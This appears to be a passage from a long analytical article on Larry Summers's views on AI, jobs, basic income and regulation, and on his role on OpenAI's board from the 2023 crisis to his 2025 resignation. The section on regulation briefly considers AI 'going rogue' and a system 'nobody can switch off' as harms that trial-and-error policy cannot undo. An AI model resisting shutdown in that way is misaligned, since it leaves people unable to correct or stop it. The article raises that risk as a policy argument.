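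Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people using AI could now do most of what the council's 35 staff did. He thinks AI could do 95% of his own first job there, which was mostly analysis and drafting, but not the chair's job of briefing the president and testifying to Congress. He thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, which Summers once ran, are safer because they spend their time running meetings and building coalitions. This is one expert's judgement, not a measurement, but it supports Summers's view that dealing with people will hold its value longest.

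More economists now take the possibility of large job losses seriously. In 2026 hundreds of economists, AI researchers and technology executives signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could create great wealth and displace many workers. The Cato Institute lists Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz and Tyler Cowen, who seldom agree on policy, among the signatories.

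### A larger state, but no basic income

When Brunnermeier asked how society should share the gains from AI, Summers began with the federal budget. He said government mainly looks after the old, provides services that have become relatively expensive, redistributes income and pays interest, with defence fifth. He thought all five would need a larger share of GDP just to work as well as they did in 1990. He and the economist Natasha Sarin had estimated the increase at about 5% of GDP, roughly $1.5 trillion a year in the 2025 US economy, though he would not put "huge weight" on the figure.

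This is the Baumol effect in a government budget, and it would exist without AI. AI could worsen it by making everything except care and teaching cheaper, or relieve it by making nurses and teachers more productive. The day after that conversation, Summers suggested that AI could raise growth enough to ease America's fiscal pressures, Caixin Global (2025) reported. Both statements can be true, because faster growth makes existing debt easier to carry but does less for services whose costs rise with incomes.

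Summers would tax those with the greatest ability to pay first. But he noted that European social democracies have less progressive tax systems than the United States, and he expected that more social insurance would require very broad taxes. He also favoured more help for struggling places. These proposals depend on most people still earning a living. Summers did not discuss what would happen if AI replaced most workers. Payroll taxes would then raise little, and a government would have to rely on taxing consumption, profits or wealth.

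Summers is "unconvinced" by a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. His first objection is that comfort without a vocation does not make people happy. He cited what he had gathered about retirement and people who inherit fortunes. This evidence is thin, and he had admitted on the medical podcast nine months earlier that he had never seen a systematic study of heirs. Supporters can also reply that a basic income does not stop anyone from working.

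His second objection is cost. Governments can easily identify some people who will not work less if they receive support, such as 86-year-olds and people with disabilities. A budget that gives 100 people $10,000 each could instead give $50,000 each to the 20 who cannot work. He called ignoring such differences "basically terrible economics", even though James Tobin and Milton Friedman had both supported universal schemes. He thought recent experiments slightly supported his view, but he had not studied them closely.

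Both objections are reasonable in an economy that needs workers, but they are much weaker in the one Summers described in Hong Kong. If AI did almost everything, it would matter little whether payments discouraged work, and withholding them would not give anyone a vocation. Summers seemed to sense this problem, saying he was "haunted" by the thought that he might have had equally clever arguments against Social Security if President Roosevelt had consulted him in 1934.

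### Regulation by trial and error

Two days after joining OpenAI's board, Summers said that the company had to be ready to cooperate with officials on regulation and national security, according to Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Says OpenAI Technology ‘Extraordinarily Important’* (2023). In June 2024 he went further, arguing that AI's ability to improve itself calls for a strong government role in making sure it is used for good, according to a summary in Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Talks Retail and AI*.

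Summers also argued that the United States should not stop developing AI. If the people most concerned about responsibility held back, he told Mounk, "others will not fear to tread". In June 2024 he said that halting development would cede the field to adversaries.

Summers prefers that government adjust its policy as AI develops, rather than stop development or leave companies alone. He told Walker that officials should know what developers are doing and stay close to them, but that committing early to one structure could be harmful if it turned out to be the wrong one. He did not think nationalisation should be the main response, since the United States never nationalised computing and reached the moon by closely controlling a project it did not wholly own. He was open to the state owning some parts of AI but could not say which. By September 2025 he was calling his approach "fast feedback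 and adaptation", which he preferred to extensive planning. He said he had very little confidence in this area and distrusted anyone who had a lot.

These positions are reasonably consistent. A government that learns as it goes needs good information about developers and the freedom to change course. It also needs independence from the companies it stays close to, and Summers, who was a director of OpenAI, did not say how to protect that independence.

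His views on security are less persuasive. He accepted that security was overwhelmingly important but warned that secrecy could discourage the research that keeps America ahead. He pointed out that Americans in the early 19th century struggled to copy British textile mills because a blueprint did not show how to run a factory well. The comparison applies to research know-how but not to a finished model, which is a file of numbers that a thief with enough computers can run immediately.

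The argument about adversaries is also in tension with what he later said about China. He told Brunnermeier that Americans had overestimated the Soviet Union around 1960 and Japan around 1990, and he suspected they were doing the same with China. If he was right, a short delay would harm the United States less than he had implied. But he added that it is prudent to make policy that allows for being wrong, which is a fair reason to protect a lead in a technology this important.

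On antitrust, Summers thought the agenda of Lina Khan, President Biden's Federal Trade Commission chair, was "mostly in the wrong direction". He saw many AI developers competing fiercely and bidding hard for researchers, the opposite of what one would expect from monopolists. That is a sound objection to breaking them up in 2025, but the same competition also gives each company a reason to cut corners on safety, which strengthens the case for regulation. Asked whether technology was concentrating too much power, he said he did not know.

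### When feedback comes too late

Trial and error works when people notice a mistake in time and can undo it. If a dangerous ability doubles in strength every six months and a law takes two years to pass, the ability will be sixteen times as strong by the time the law passes. If the harm is the release of a deadly virus, or an AI system that nobody can switch off, people may have no chance to correct their first mistake. Summers's own view that self-improvement could bring a profound discontinuity within a decade makes this objection to trial and error harder to dismiss.

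In early 2024, Mounk asked Summers about AI going rogue, and whether people could contain a destructive technology for thousands of years when they had rarely managed to stop one from spreading. Summers said he did not mean to minimise the risks and wanted "checks and balances" against a disastrous discontinuity. He took some comfort from the fact that no country had used nuclear weapons in war for 78 years, but warned that such restraint does not happen automatically.

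The nuclear precedent does not support the case for relying on feedback. Congress gave the federal government a monopoly over fissile material in 1946, and later treaties added international inspections. Governments adopted these controls without waiting for a nuclear war to reveal their mistakes.

In 2025 Summers said that attempts to plan society around new technologies were at least as likely to go wrong as right, "possibly catastrophically wrong". This is a serious argument against planning how everyone will live with AI, but it has little bearing on narrower precautions that require no vision of the future society, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release. He did not say how feedback would deal with a harm that nobody can reverse.

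Summers also does not appear to have taken a public position on any specific AI bill. He had an obvious occasion to do so in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models. OpenAI opposed it while he was a director, as did Google and Meta. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), opponents objected that it regulated how companies develop models instead of the harms from their use. Summers's preference for feedback fits this objection, but that is not enough to attribute OpenAI's position to him.

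Summers acknowledged the danger of catastrophic risk but did not estimate it. Later in the conversation with Mounk, he named populist nationalism as the greatest threat to future prosperity and added climate change, pandemics and global disorder. He did not list AI, but the question was about the economy and the two had just finished discussing AI.

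## Two years on OpenAI's board

Summers joined OpenAI's board in November 2023 under the deal that reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, days after the previous board had fired him. Summers had strong opinions about AI and the economy but had never run an AI company, and he soon had to help judge whether the firing had been justified.

### The crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm that could raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both. The directors therefore owed their duty to the mission. Most of them were independent and held no shares. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no vote on the board.

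On 17 November 2023, four directors removed Altman as chief executive and from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. The directors gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he quit in protest.

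The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not hold the company together without him. Within three days, Microsoft moved to hire both men and promised to take any employee who wanted to follow (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*). Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and Altman return, and Sutskever publicly supported it. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair it, with Summers and D'Angelo as the other members.

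### Why Summers

Altman had proposed these three names to Microsoft's executives by text earlier that evening, and the messages became an exhibit at a trial in 2026. According to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was smart "but so mercurial" and called him too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers, given their conversations and the state of the negotiations, and asked whether the others could live with it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked to call Summers that night.

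Altman's wording suggests a compromise rather than a free choice. Nadella later testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. Even so, Altman had a say in choosing the people who would oversee him, two of whom later reviewed his dismissal.

Metz (2025) reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* that OpenAI wanted Summers for his ties to Wall Street and Washington. Those ties were useful to a company that needed a great deal of money and expected regulation. Nadella said at the trial that he had wanted a board mature enough to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up", and that he had not thought safety was the problem.

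Some of OpenAI's staff were worried about safety under the new board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). This was true of Summers, who had a layman's knowledge of the technology. Business Insider noted that Toner and McCauley had also been the only women on the old board, and the new one had none until March 2024. Summers was an awkward choice in that respect because in 2005, as president of Harvard, he had caused outrage by suggesting that innate differences between the sexes held women back in science and mathematics. He apologised for the remarks.

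Confino called Summers the surprise addition to the board and listed his directorships at the payments company Block, the property firm Doma Holdings and the software company Skillsoft. Since 2011 he had also been a special adviser to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI. He therefore had a link to an investor while serving on a board whose independence from investors was supposed to protect OpenAI's mission.

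In October 2024 Summers told Walker that he spent about a day a week on OpenAI. He spent part of that time learning the technology from blogs, video tutorials and conversations with staff. Altman once asked whether he wanted to learn to program the models, and he said he was too old. He wanted the kind of understanding that someone can have of physics without learning the mathematics of tensors. He spent the rest of the time on the company itself, which had grown so quickly that it had "all sorts of governance challenges and issues". A day a week is a serious commitment for an outside director, but it would not have made him a specialist in AI safety.

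### The WilmerHale review

The new board had promised an independent review of the crisis. On 8 December 2023, OpenAI announced that Taylor and Summers were the two members of the committee overseeing it, later called the Special Committee. D'Angelo, who had taken part in the dismissal, was not a member. Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, where Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin led the review.

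WilmerHale's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, their advisers, executives and other witnesses, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They briefed Taylor and Summers several times during the investigation. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report.

WilmerHale concluded that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board had led to his dismissal. It found that the decision had not been driven by concerns about product safety or security, the pace of AI development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. The old directors had believed that removing Altman would ease internal management problems, and had not expected it to destabilise the company. They had acted quickly and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale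 found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The dismissal may still have been reasonable even though WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct did not require it, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts. The firm also found that the old board's public statement had "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. This confirms that the directors sincerely blamed a lack of candour, but the published summary contains no finding on whether Altman had misled them.

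Taylor and Summers then recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. They based this recommendation on WilmerHale's work, but it was not one of the law firm's published findings. Taylor said the board's support for Altman and Brockman was unanimous. Since Taylor and Summers had both joined the board under the deal that restored Altman, publishing the full report would have helped considerably to show that they had judged him independently.

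With the summary, the board announced new corporate governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, and additional board committees, including one on mission and strategy. Altman rejoined the board, and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive and lawyer; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

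These measures addressed some of the weaknesses the crisis had exposed. A hotline gives staff a way to reach directors if a chief executive withholds information, though it works only if staff trust the board to act. It is also harder for a few members to rush a larger board into a decision. Apart from the review, OpenAI announced the changes as the work of the whole board, and no public record shows which of them Summers proposed.

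### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley defended Altman's dismissal in The Economist on 26 May 2024, and Taylor and Summers replied there four days later. The reply is the best public evidence of what Summers thought of Altman, because he signed it.

The two sides disagreed first about why the old board had fired Altman. Toner and McCauley blamed "long-standing patterns of behavior" by Altman that had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols", according to Editor & Publisher's *Former OpenAI execs call out the company's lack of transparency*. They also accused him of fostering a "toxic culture of lying", as The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reported. Taylor and Summers replied that WilmerHale had found the decision did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development.

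Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, argued in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that this missed the point, because the old board had complained about candour, not an immediate danger. He added that Taylor and Summers had left out WilmerHale's finding of a breakdown in trust. He quoted examples from Toner, who said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures, and that he had lied to other directors to try to force her out.

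Marcus was right about the omission, which was serious because Taylor and Summers knew the findings better than almost anyone. But he went too far in claiming that they had not engaged with the substance at all. Kachwala's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* reports that they wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact with the company they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and collegial with his managers. That claim does address candour, but it is weak evidence about the earlier period, because a chief executive who has just lost his job over a lack of candour has strong reason to be forthcoming with the next board.

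Toner and McCauley drew the wider lesson that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves and that governments had to regulate them. They saw bad signs for self-government in Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff. Taylor and Summers were closer to them on regulation. They accepted that effective regulation was needed and mentioned OpenAI's talks with officials. Two days before their reply appeared, OpenAI had announced a safety and security committee led by directors, as it began training its next model. The committee gave the board a more direct role in safety, but OpenAI was still governing itself because it appointed its own overseers.

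### The evidence at the Musk trial

Witnesses took up the argument again under oath after Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, claimed that they had betrayed its charitable mission to enrich themselves. By then he owned a competitor, xAI.

In a recorded deposition, McCauley said the old board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She described lies, repeated crises and resistance to oversight, and said senior leaders had raised concerns too. Altman acknowledged a "breakdown of trust" but denied trying to deceive the board, and blamed the dispute on misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

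The most damaging testimony for Altman came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said he had once told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). If she was right, his candour affected safety, because directors cannot supervise safety reviews when they receive false information about them. The old board might therefore have had a safety reason for wanting a chief executive it could believe, even if it had no particular fear about any product. Taylor and Summers had written as though ruling out a safety motive settled the matter.

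Other evidence favoured the company. Zico Kolter, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who joined the board in August 2024, testified that he had not seen OpenAI put profit above safety. He said about 200 people worked on safety, training models to behave properly, monitoring their use and preparing for serious risks. Campbell's complaint was about longer-term work. Her team had considered what AGI might do to the world, including the danger of a few companies gaining too much power, and OpenAI dissolved it in 2024. Kolter's account shows that OpenAI still invested in making its products safe, but it does not address her complaint. Summers was a director when OpenAI closed the team, though no public evidence ties him to that decision.

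On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits. OpenAI clearly won the case, but the verdict did not settle whether Altman had been honest with the old board or whether OpenAI had stayed true to its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that Musk said he would appeal.

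### The case for a public benefit corporation

In October 2025, before the trial, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI also removed the arm's original cap on what investors could earn.

Summers had defended the idea a year earlier. He told Walker that such a company could have "all the incentives to responsible stewardship" of a nonprofit. He argued that commercial motives can dominate an organisation without owners, and gave nonprofit hospitals as an example. He also said that the law limits how far nonprofits can control for-profit companies, and that OpenAI needed a structure that could credibly raise capital. He did not think the change reflected a wish to move away from the public interest.

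The hospital comparison is good evidence that nonprofit status does not guarantee good behaviour. OpenAI was itself an example, since its nonprofit board oversaw a business in which employees held very valuable stakes. But neither example shows that public benefit corporations will behave as well as nonprofits. To show that, Summers needed examples of such companies giving up large profits for their public purpose, and he offered none.

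Removing the profit cap changed investors' incentives. Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion and the company caps the return at ten times that amount. Once the investor has received $10 billion, any further profit on its stake goes to the nonprofit, so the investor has no financial reason to press for faster growth or greater risks. Without the cap, the investor gains from every further dollar of profit. The difference matters most if OpenAI builds AGI and becomes enormously profitable, the case its founders had in mind.

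One of OpenAI's own expert witnesses helped undermine the legal part of Summers's argument. Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, testified that having for-profit affiliates was "pretty much the norm" for large nonprofits, and cited Mozilla and the pasta sauce maker Newman's Own as businesses under nonprofit control. Summers did not say which legal limits he meant, and OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controlled the company after the restructuring.

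The evidence better supported what he said about capital. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and the foundation's minority stake was worth about $200 billion, making the foundation one of the richest nonprofits in the world. Altman testified that he did not believe he could have raised much more than that for a nonprofit any other way.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's lawyers, replied that the foundation could have received more. He testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in both a 2023 deal with Microsoft and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. His opinion relied on facts that Musk's side asked him to assume, and the judge restricted evidence about the restructuring because it happened after Musk sued. The trial therefore did not establish whether the foundation got a fair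 price.

The foundation's control of the company is harder to judge than its finances. In May 2026 the foundation had eight directors, seven of whom also sat on the board of the public benefit corporation, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The eighth, Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat only on the foundation's board. The overlap could keep the mission in view when the company makes decisions, but it also means that nearly the same people represent both the foundation and investors when their interests conflict. Kolter's separate position is a useful protection, though the other seven directors can outvote him.

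Because the foundation kept control, the restructuring is an imperfect test of Summers's claim. If OpenAI acts responsibly, the reason may be the nonprofit's control rather than the corporate form he defended. A harder test would come if a profitable product looked unsafe and the directors had to decide whether to delay it. Summers was on the board when OpenAI completed the change, so he shares responsibility for it, but his vote is not public.

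### The resignation

Summers left the board within weeks of the restructuring, for unrelated reasons. In November 2025 the House Oversight Committee released documents from the estate of Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting prostitution from a minor and died in 2019 while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. The documents included correspondence between Epstein and Summers.

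On 17 November Summers said in a statement that he was "deeply ashamed" of his actions and took full responsibility for his "misguided decision to continue communicating with Mr. Epstein". He said he would keep teaching but step back from public commitments, as part of an effort to rebuild trust and repair relationships with the people closest to him. Hutchinson (2025), in *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations*, reported that no survivor had accused Summers of wrongdoing and that no evidence in the public record suggested he was involved in Epstein's crimes.

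Two days later he resigned from OpenAI's board "in line with" that announcement. He said he was grateful to have served, excited about the company's potential and looking forward to following its progress. The board replied that it respected his decision and appreciated "his many contributions and the perspective he brought". Neither he nor the company mentioned any disagreement about its direction.

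His other public roles ended at about the same time. Bloomberg confirmed that he would no longer be a paid contributor to its television channel, and The New York Times decided not to renew his contract as an opinion writer. Metz wrote that Summers was also giving up his chairmanship of the Center for Global Development, a fellowship at the Center for American Progress and a role at the Budget Lab at Yale. Harvard opened a new investigation into his links with Epstein, and he resigned his professorship there in February 2026.
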